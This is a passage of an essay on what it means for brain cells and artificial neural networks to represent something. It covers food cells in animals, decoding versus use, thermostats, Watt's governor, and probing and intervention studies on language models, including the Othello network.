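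A cell like this seems to mean "food worth eating now", which fits its firing better than "food here". If it meant only "food here", it would fail to signal the food every time a full monkey looked at a banana. The better reading also explains why the cell's response depends on both the banana and what the monkey has just eaten. This content is partly a report that food is present and partly a recommendation to eat it, which fits Millikan's idea that some signals are both.

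In *The latency of activation of neurones in the lateral hypothalamus*, Rolls, Sanghera and Roper-Hall (1979) investigated whether the cells could control what the monkey did. They opened a shutter to reveal food and measured how soon the cells responded. The cells became active before the monkey responded to the food, and their activity predicted its response. The activity could therefore have helped cause the response, but a signal can also precede and predict an action without helping to produce it, for example if it is a copy of the signal that does.

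### Why decoding is not enough

Jain and colleagues also trained a decoder, a computer program that learned to tell from the pattern of activity in nearby voxels whether someone was looking at food. It succeeded across a wide area, including places that respond most strongly to faces. This does not show that the face area represents food too. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), J. Brendan Ritchie (who also led the study of food and tools), David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticised the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if researchers can decode something from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

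A decoder will use any difference in brain activity that helps it give the right answer. Suppose food makes one set of voxels in the face area slightly more active than usual and another set slightly less active. A decoder trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn this difference, but the cells that receive signals from the face area might respond only to its total activity, which could be the same with and without food. The decoder would then succeed by using information that had no effect on the rest of the brain.

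Gerwin Schalk and colleagues were able to test whether the face area uses its information about things other than faces. *Facephenes and rainbows* (2017) describes their patient, who had electrodes on the underside of his brain for medical reasons. When they stimulated his face area, he saw an illusory face on whatever he was looking at. He never reported an illusory object of any other kind. This was only one patient, and a current strong enough to feel may be too crude to reproduce the faint pattern that a decoder picks up. But the result doesn't support the idea that the face area also represents food.

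We can learn more from recordings by comparing the times when people succeed at a task with the times when they fail. Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher did this in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance* (2007). They asked people to sort objects into categories, showing each object so briefly that people often made mistakes. The researchers could work out an object's category from the pattern of activity in both the early visual cortex, which is laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex, a later area that responds to objects. The pattern in the later area was stronger when people gave the right answer, while the pattern in the early area was equally strong whether they were right or wrong.

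Williams, Dang and Kanwisher concluded that the brain used the pattern in the later area for the task, but not the one in the early area. The first conclusion seems more secure than the second. People could not have done the task unless signals from the early visual cortex had reached the later area. The result shows only that the coarse pattern a scanner could measure in the early area did not correlate with success. Even in the later area, attention might have both strengthened the pattern and improved performance, without the pattern itself having helped.

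### Intersection information

These comparisons test for what Stefano Panzeri and colleagues call intersection information. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior* (2017), they define it as the part of a signal's information about a stimulus that also informs the animal's choice. A signal can carry a lot of mutual information about food but no intersection information if none of the information about food affects what the animal does.

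Suppose an animal chooses between two boxes on 1,000 trials, and the bread is in each box on half of them. A signal in the animal's brain indicates the correct box on 900 trials. Only this signal guides the choice, and the animal follows it 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right. The animal will then choose correctly on 720 of the 900 trials when the signal is right and on 20 of the 100 when it is wrong, for a total of 740.

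The signal carries 0.53 bits about where the bread is, like the food cell that was right on 90 of 100 occasions. The choice is right only 74 per cent of the time, so it carries less of the one bit that would settle where the bread is:

1 + 0.74 log₂ 0.74 + 0.26 log₂ 0.26 ≈ 0.17 bits.

The bread affected the choice only through the signal, so the intersection information is 0.17 bits. The other 0.36 bits in the signal did not affect the choice.

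Suppose a second animal has an equally reliable signal but ignores it and chooses by smell. It also chooses correctly on 740 trials, but its mistakes are unrelated to the signal's errors.

| | Correct choices when the signal is right (900 trials) | Correct choices when the signal is wrong (100 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal that follows the signal | 720 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
| Animal that ignores the signal | 666 (74%) | 74 (74%) |

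The signal carries 0.53 bits about the bread in both animals, so a decoder would do equally well with either. The signal also predicts the second animal's choices, agreeing with them on 692 of the 1,000 trials, but only because both are usually right. A researcher who checked only whether the signal predicted the choice could easily think that the animal was using it, and some methods of estimating intersection information would also give a value above zero. The animals differ on the trials where the signal is wrong, because its errors mislead the first animal but have no effect on the second.

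However, the first row of the table could also come from an animal that ignores the signal and follows another that is wrong on the same trials. More recording might not reveal this, since the two signals might always occur together. Panzeri and colleagues therefore recommend changing the signal directly. If the experimenter makes it indicate the left box when the bread is on the right, and the animal goes left, we have much better reason to think the animal uses the signal.

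### Making animals eat and hunt

Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) combined recording with stimulation in the monkey hypothalamus. They report that monkeys would work to stimulate the region that contained the food cells, and worked less when they were full. The stimulation therefore seems to have something in common with the reward of eating. But an electric current affects all the cells and fibres near the electrode, so we can't be sure that the food cells were responsible.

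In *Interacting neural ensembles in orbitofrontal cortex for social and feeding behaviour* (2019), Joshua Jennings and colleagues recorded from cells in the mouse's orbitofrontal cortex and sorted them by whether they responded to feeding, to other mice or to neither. They then used light to activate small groups of these cells, which they could select individually. According to the summary in *Glial cells in anorexia*, activating the feeding cells made mice eat more, and activating the social cells made them eat less. Activating cells that had responded to neither had no effect on eating.

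This is a much better test than recording or stimulation alone, because the cells that respond to feeding also promote it. But a mouse might lap up more of a liquid because it tastes better, because the mouse feels hungrier, or because the cells drive licking movements. We can distinguish these explanations only by changing the animal's situation.

| What the stimulated cells might contribute | If there is nothing to eat | If the animal is full |
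|---|---|---|
| A representation of food | It goes to where the food seems to be | It ignores the "food" or tries to store it |
| A drive to eat | It searches for food | It looks for food anyway |
| A motor command | It makes eating movements | It makes the same movements |

In *Integrated Control of Predatory Hunting by the Central Nucleus of the Amygdala* (2017), Wenfei Han and colleagues activated cells in the central nucleus of the amygdala in mice. The amygdala is a small structure deep in the brain, best known for its part in fear. The mice chased and bit crickets, and also attacked artificial prey and inedible things such as bottle caps. With nothing to attack, they moved their jaws and paws as if eating. They did not attack other mice.

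A single motor command might explain the eating movements, but not how the mice could chase a cricket wherever it ran. The researchers traced the chase and the bite to separate pathways from the amygdala. Mice with damage to one pathway still pursued prey but could not bite it properly, while mice with damage to the other were slow to start the pursuit. Hungry mice also hunted more vigorously, as we would expect if the cells contributed to a drive.

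The stimulated mice attacked whatever was actually in front of them, so they must have used other signals to locate it. The amygdala cells seem to contribute something more like "hunt" than "there's a cricket". But the stimulation could also have made the mice mistake a bottle cap for a cricket, which would lead to the same attack. The same doubt applies to toads that hunt when an experimenter stimulates the tectum, although Ewert had better evidence that his cells distinguish one kind of object from another.

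An effect on eating is even weaker evidence that cells represent food when the cells don't respond to food. *The anterior insular cortex unilaterally controls feeding* reports that silencing cells that respond to unpleasant signals from the gut made mice approach food more often and eat more of it. These cells probably make a mouse stop eating when it feels ill, rather than represent food. In *Natural locus coeruleus dynamics during feeding*, mice ate less when experimenters activated a group of cells for 10 seconds after the mice picked up a pellet. These cells normally become quieter while a mouse eats, but the experimenters suggest that activating them may have distracted the mice, in which case a loud noise might have had the same effect.

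Other cells may affect eating only because they affect whatever the animal is doing. *The dynamic state of a prefrontal–hypothalamic–midbrain circuit commands behavioral transitions* describes stimulating two connected parts of the hypothalamus out of step with each other. Mice stimulated this way carried on with what they had just started, whether that was eating or investigating another mouse. Someone who had tested only feeding could have mistaken this effect for a food signal or a drive to eat.

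A signal can also be about food and make an animal eat less. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) describes recordings of how cells in a mouse's olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose, responded to the smell of food. The experimenters delivered the smell in a way that copied the sniffing of hungry mice. When they then used light to imitate the timing of the cells' activity in fibres that run from the bulb to the medial septum, the mice ate less. Preparing to stop eating can be an appropriate response to the smell of food, because the animal may be about to eat a lot of it. We would have missed this signal if we had looked only for signals that increased eating.

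But the experimenters probably imitated the timing of the natural signal better than its pattern across cells, because only a small proportion of the cells they recorded responded to food smells, whereas light acts on many fibres at once. A useful experiment would activate only the cells that had responded to food, as Jennings and colleagues did, and then only cells that had responded to some other smell.

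Brette doubts that we can understand a brain by showing that the firing of one cell causes one kind of behaviour. He points out that this would fail even for a set of gears, because what each gear does depends on how the others are connected. He is right that activating a few cells does not explain how a mouse feeds itself, because the same cells might have a different effect, or none, if the rest of the brain were in another state. But Dennett's criterion requires only that a food signal help to control behaviour, which an experimenter can test when the mouse is hungry, full or frightened.

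### What researchers mean by "representation"

These experiments would be easier to interpret if neuroscientists agreed on what a representation is. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers for *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). The pair described cases in which a brain responded to something and asked whether various descriptions fitted. People in all three fields were unsure which kinds of brain activity involved representation, and they preferred to say that the brain responded to the stimulus. Favela and Machery consider whether scientists should reform the word or give it up.

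Other researchers have tried to say what evidence is needed to call something a representation. In *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording propose that a representation correlates with what it represents, affects behaviour, and serves some goal by doing so. In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024), Stephan Pohl and colleagues ask for a signal that responds to a feature, does not respond to other features, stays the same when irrelevant things change, and is used later in the brain. Both proposals are close to Dennett's, although Pohl and colleagues say less about whether the behaviour is appropriate.

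By either standard, work on the human food strips has so far shown little more than that they respond to food. We could avoid the dispute by saying only that the strips "respond to" food, which is probably the better description for these experiments. That would not help much with the cells that Jennings and colleagues stimulated, because we would still want to know whether those cells help a mouse to recognise food, to want it or to lick.

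## Thermostats, governors and neural networks

A simple thermostat leaves much less room for doubt, because we know what every part does and who put it there. It contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm up. When the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch and turns on the boiler. When the room warms up, the strip bends back and the boiler goes off. The bending is normally caused by a cold room, and it controls a response that suits a cold room. If a link of this kind is enough for content, then even a simple thermostat has states with content.

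### The thermostat's beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, accepted this. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that we can legitimately say a thermostat believes that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He admitted that we can understand thermostats without saying so, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. But he thought a simple case made it clearer what we are doing when we ascribe beliefs.

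The thermostat even seems capable of error. If someone puts a lamp under it, the strip stays warm and the heating stays off while the room gets colder. We could say that the strip misrepresents the room as warm, or that it correctly represents itself as warm. We faced the same choice with the pebble.

Dennett also used the thermostat as an example. As Bennett reports it, Dennett says the thermostat closes the switch because it perceives that the temperature is below 65 degrees, wants it to be 65, and thinks that closing the switch will achieve this. Bennett objects that a single rule about the strip and the switch covers everything the thermostat does, so we don't need to mention content. His objection also applies to living things. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, and he would not explain its behaviour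 by beliefs about food.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett pointed out that a thermostat is so loosely tied to heating that we could connect the same device to something else and let it regulate that. He then imagined a thermostat that could also see the occupants shivering, close the windows and order more fuel. Each addition would leave fewer other things that its states could be about. Bennett also thinks the difference between a thermostat and an animal is one of degree, but he adds that some things are too low to be on the scale at all.

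Dennett's 1969 criterion seems to exclude the thermostat for another reason. It requires behaviour that is appropriate given the system's needs, and a thermostat doesn't need warmth, though the people and pipes in the house do.

### The governor's arms

James Watt's governor kept a steam engine running at a steady speed while its load and steam pressure varied. The engine turned an upright spindle that had two hinged arms with a heavy ball at the end of each. If the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and rose, and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. If it slowed down, the arms fell and the valve opened.

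The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) to argue that a system can control something well without representing it. He compared it with an imaginary governor that measures the engine's speed, compares the measurement with a target, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. That governor would need a symbol for the speed. Watt's has only arms, whose movement follows an equation:

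d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r depends on friction. When the speed is steady and the arms have stopped rising or falling, the equation reduces to

cos θ = g / (l n²ω²).

If the arms are 30 centimetres long, they swing out to about 34 degrees from vertical when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and to about 53 degrees at 70 turns. Below about 55 turns they hang straight down, so their angle no longer varies with speed.

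Van Gelder denied that the arms' angle represents the speed. He argued that a correlation would not be enough, and that the two correlate only when the engine is running steadily. If the load suddenly drops and the spindle's speed jumps from 60 to 70 turns, the arms are still near 34 degrees and take time to rise. As they rise, they change the speed they are responding to. He thought that two quantities that continuously affect each other are too closely connected for one to represent the other.

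William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms does stand in for the speed, because the valve responds to the speed through the angle. On this view, the delay supports the case for representation, because while the arms lag, the valve is set for 60 turns when the spindle is making 70, and we can describe the governor as briefly in error.

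In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* (2000), Anthony Chemero allowed that we can call the angle of the governor's arms a representation, but thought that doing so adds nothing once we have the equations. Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, similarly separates the claim that we can sometimes explain behaviour without representations from the stronger claim that ascribing them to parts of a system is a confusion. The governor example supports only the first claim.

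The equation for the arms does leave out the governor's goal, which is to keep the engine at a steady speed. Suppose an engineer fits the linkage backwards, so that the valve opens as the arms rise. The same equation would still describe the arms, and at any steady speed they would settle at the same angle as before, but the engine would race or stall. We have to mention the goal to explain what is wrong, but that is not yet a reason to say that the angle has content.

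### Ramsey's demand

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asked anyone who calls an internal state a representation to explain how it does the job of representing. A state that responds reliably to one thing and causes another may only be a step in a causal chain. His example was a gun's firing pin, which moves when someone pulls the trigger and, by moving, sets off the cartridge. Gunsmiths put the pin there because it depends on the trigger in this way, but nobody would say it represents the trigger being pulled.

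Ramsey thought that many of the "detectors" in neuroscience are like the firing pin. This seriously challenges Dretske's view that an indicator becomes a representation when learning recruits it because of what it indicates. Ramsey replied that a part can be useful because it depends reliably on something, without being used as a representation of that thing. He could say the same about Dennett's food signal, which might be just one link in a causal chain from the loaf to the jaw.

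Ramsey did accept that some internal models are representations. A map can guide a traveller because its parts are arranged like the streets, and he thought that an internal model could guide behaviour in the same way. Alex Morgan argued in *Representations Gone Mental* (2014) that this does not separate models from detectors as Ramsey wanted, because a detector with several states can also match the structure of what it detects. The angles of the governor's arms, for example, come in the same order as the engine's speeds. Morgan concluded that even plants contain structures of the kind Ramsey accepted. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defended the distinction in *Structural representations* (2017). They argued that a map guides successful action because it is similar to the territory, so a less accurate map should produce worse navigation, whereas it is harder to say that a firing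 pin works because it is similar to something.

Another reply is that the signals most likely to be about food have no single effect to pass on. Their effects depend on whether the animal is hungry, full or feeding young, so they do more than a firing pin. This is a matter of degree, though, because a gun's safety catch also makes the effect of pulling the trigger depend on something else. Ramsey's demand gives good reason to doubt that the simplest links between detection and control have content, but it doesn't show where content begins.

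### Whose goals count?

The careless engineer's governor was faulty because the people who ran the engine wanted it to keep a steady speed. Dennett mentions governed engines that "hunt", which means that the governor overcompensates and the speed swings widely around the desired speed. It is the people running the engine who desire that speed, since the engine itself has no desires.

Dennett did not rule out machines having minds. In his thesis he allows that a machine could match whatever a mind or brain does, though he attaches little importance to the point. He adds that a computer solves problems without "knowing" whether its signals refer to missile trajectories, taxpayers or votes, which only its operators know. He thought the brain was just as blind to the sources of its signals, but that evolution, pain and pleasure, rather than a designer, made its responses appropriate.

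But a designer and a user can want different things. Suppose a company makes thermostats for living rooms, and Anna puts one in her shed to protect her seedlings from frost. The strip's bending might mean "too cold for people" if its content comes from the company's purpose, or "too cold for seedlings" if it comes from Anna's. "Below five degrees" would fit either purpose, provided she has set the thermostat to five. So the choice between designer and user affects some descriptions of the content more than others.

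If the goals belong to people, perhaps the content does too. Raleigh discusses a favourite example of Dennett's, an electronic calculator. If its numerals have meaning only because people use them to do mathematics, an exact copy that formed by chance in outer space would not be calculating anything. Even so, an engineer explaining the calculator would find it extremely useful to say that one part subtracts and another carries the one. Raleigh argues that content which depends on people in this way can still be genuine and help to explain things, as the content of a printed sentence can.

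Neural networks are harder to classify, because nobody decides what most of their parts should do. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. During training, another program measures the error in each output, and the connections change slightly to reduce it. After millions of repetitions, some internal patterns control the output because they depend on something that helped to get the answer right. This is quite close to what Dretske meant by recruitment. Shea also holds that learning with feedback can give a system functions. A trained network could therefore have states whose content no designer intended and no user knows about.

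The engineers chose the measure of error, but that doesn't seem to make the goal only theirs. Breeders choose which sheepdogs have puppies, and we don't usually conclude that only the breeder recognises sheep. A better objection is that a sheepdog has needs, such as food and rest, while nothing goes badly for a network when its error is high. Training doesn't supply needs, though it can supply a standard that explains why the network came to work as it does. Whether that is enough for content depends on whether content requires needs.

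### Probes and interventions

Researchers mostly use two tools to find out what a network's internal states represent. The first is a probe. They run the network on many inputs, record the activity of its units as a list of numbers, and label each input with the property that interests them. They train a small separate program to predict the label from the numbers. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that training such a program can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the activity and the property. So a probe tests the afferent half of Dennett's criterion, just as the physiologist did when she matched the cell's firing to the food.

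A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe for parts of speech might rely on how common a word is, which is correlated with its part of speech. A sufficiently complex probe can also do well by exploiting noise. Researchers therefore sometimes use a control task, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). They assign a random label to each word and test whether the probe can learn those labels too. If it can, it may be memorising words.

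The second tool, intervention, tests the efferent half. The researchers change the activity while the network is running and see what happens to its output. They can do this much more precisely than in a brain because they can record every unit, set any of them to an exact value, and run the same input again.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines these tools in a test for representation. A pattern of activity represents a property if it meets three conditions:

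1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A successful probe shows that the first condition is met. If H is the uncertainty about the property and L is the probe's average error on new examples, both in bits, then the activity carries at least H − L bits about the property. Suppose two labels are equally common, and the probe gives its guess a probability of 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten. Then H is 1 and L is about 0.47, so the activity carries at least 0.53 bits, the same figure as for the food cell that was right on 90 of 100 occasions.

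Harding proposes testing the second condition by removing the information about the property while leaving everything else as it was. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) has to continue "the man with the children". Before the intervention, it gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output has changed, but we have no evidence that it was using the information we meant to remove.

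This test can give a false negative or a false positive. The researcher may remove information in the form that her probe can read but leave it intact in the form that the rest of the network uses, and so wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. Or she may damage other information at the same time and wrongly attribute the effect to the property she is testing. Harding therefore recommends using many probes, both for that property and for others that the intervention should leave unchanged.

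We test the third condition by looking at the model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If she changes the model's activity to indicate a noun, and the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence, she has evidence that it had misrepresented the word. This is a good test because it explains a particular failure, rather than only showing that failures are possible.

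However, a thermostat could pass all three tests. Its strip carries information about the room's temperature. If we hold the strip still, the thermostat controls the temperature less well. If a lamp is warming the strip while the room is cold, we can bend the strip to the position that fits the room's temperature, and the heating comes on and warms the room. The thermostat could pass because Harding deliberately takes the task as given, without asking whose task it is. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks rather than a full theory of representation. They specify what a state represents relative to a task, so they are not a reply to McCarthy's critics.

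Even choosing the task can be difficult. Harding notes that developers first train a language model to predict text, and then often tune it with a different measure of success, so a response might suit one goal and not another. It is also unclear whether what a model picks up from a single prompt should count as learning.

### The Othello network

A board game avoids some of these difficulties, because its rules determine which moves are legal. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times since they were placed.

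In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a list of squares, such as "E3", without the board or the rules. Before training, its top prediction was an illegal move 93 per cent of the time. After training, the figure on new games was 0.01 per cent. To check that the network hadn't memorised the games, they trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

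They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which just adds up the activity with different weights, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. A more complex probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at its best. To check whether the complex probe was itself computing the board from the moves, the experimenters used the same kind of probe on an untrained network. It was wrong at least 25 per cent of the time, so training had evidently made the board much easier to recover.

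To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. If the disc on E6 was white, for example, they adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output for E6 changed to black, then let the network continue. They had to repeat the change at each later layer, because those layers also drew on earlier, unaltered activity. If the network was using the information, it should then predict moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

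For each position, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it left out.

| Altered boards | Errors without the intervention | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that could arise in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that could not | 2.59 | 0.06 |

In the second row, the network's predictions fitted a board that it could not have learned about from any legal game. We would expect more mistakes if the intervention had only disrupted the network. This is strong evidence for use, and it comes close to a deliberately induced misrepresentation, since the altered activity led to moves that suited the wrong board. To find a natural case, one could look for a position where the network predicts an illegal move and the probe gives the wrong colour for some disc. If correcting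 that colour made the network predict a legal move instead, it would meet Harding's third condition too.

How the network uses the board can also help us describe what it represents. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds after all if it sorts the discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. This makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". "My disc" is therefore probably a better description than "black disc", though the network has no side of its own and predicts both players' moves.

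Li and colleagues also trained a version of the network on championship games, in which people were trying to win. When they changed squares one at a time in the first network, the squares that most affected a prediction were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too. We would expect this if training determines how a network uses its information, because an expert's choice of move depends on much more of the board than its legality does.

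Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. All seven learned similar features of the board, and they report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching these features to the real board without supervision. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network. It is weaker evidence that all seven models use these features to choose their moves, since similar features could differ in what they control.

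### Readable but not used

Ordinary language gives a network many more ways to carry information that it doesn't act on. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had to pick one of about 50 candidate answers. The researchers trained a probe on the model's final-layer activity from the trials it got wrong. The probe found the right answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance. By the final layer, a model has little left to do but turn its activity into an answer, so the correct information seems to have reached the last step and had no effect.

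In these trials, the model resembles Dennett's animal, which starves beside a loaf while its food signal fires. But the model picked the right answer on about a quarter of the trials. If the same kind of activity controlled the answer on those trials, it would still represent the right answer when the model fails, because activity of that kind sometimes has its proper effect. We treated a food signal that dies out after two cells the same way. To find out whether the activity controlled the successful answers, the researchers would have to intervene on those trials as well.

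*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a probe can detect in a language model and what the model answers. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking. A probe could detect the direction of cause and effect from the models' activity, but their "yes" or "no" answers to the same questions didn't express it. The researchers also removed the relevant part of the activity, or swapped it between the two questions, to find out what it did. Without such checks, we couldn't tell whether a model ignores the information or uses it for something other than answering yes or no.

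A model sometimes uses only part of the information a probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Google's Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into thousands of "features". They ranked these features once by how closely each matched what the probe detects, and again by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 16 features in the two rankings had only two in common, and the top 200 had only 22.

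The researchers next told the model to give false answers, and removed groups of features to see how often its answer changed. Removing 16 features from both rankings changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's reading, so a researcher who watched only the probe would have picked the wrong features.

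The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12 per cent of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent. The shared features still had the larger effect, but this is one preprint about one model and one task.

It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In a set of 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, without making the answers more accurate. We would expect this whether the features meant "this statement is true" or "say True". As with the food signal that might mean "eat", we need to see what else the features affect. If they represent truth, they should also matter when the model does something other than answer "True" or "False", such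 as correcting a mistake in a paragraph or choosing which of two sources to rely on.

The same caution applies to planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) examines whether a model writing a story carries information about events it hasn't reached yet. The researchers separate two results: reading such an event from the model's activity, and changing the story by altering that activity. A probe might predict a later wedding because the present sentence mentions a ring, even if nothing in the model is preparing for one.

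### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can also give the wrong answer. They often produce activity that the network would never produce by itself, as a surgeon's electrode can in a brain. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with a wide range of methods. Some of these changes are harmless because they affect nothing later in the network, but others can switch on a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works.

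*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested how easily this could happen. The researchers planted extra pathways in networks that stayed silent on all the test prompts, so the networks' ordinary behaviour didn't change. They then used distributed alignment search, a method that is trained to find the part of a network's activity that will change the output as the researcher expects. On a task involving gender, between 81 and 100 per cent of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. The method selects any activity that produces the expected change, so it tends to find such a pathway if there is one.

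The results were much more reassuring when nobody had planted anything. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language model, at most 0.8 per cent of the successful interventions relied on units that were active outside their normal range. This suggests that misleading successes are uncommon in these models, although the check can miss a pathway in which no single unit is unusually active.

An intervention shows that a network can use some information, but we want to know whether it normally does. Li and colleagues' boards from legal play are useful here, because the network could at least have been given the altered position. An even better test would be to find two real games that differ in the colour of one disc, and copy the activity for that disc from one game to the other. The copied activity would then come from an ordinary game, although its combination with the rest of the network's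 activity might still be new.
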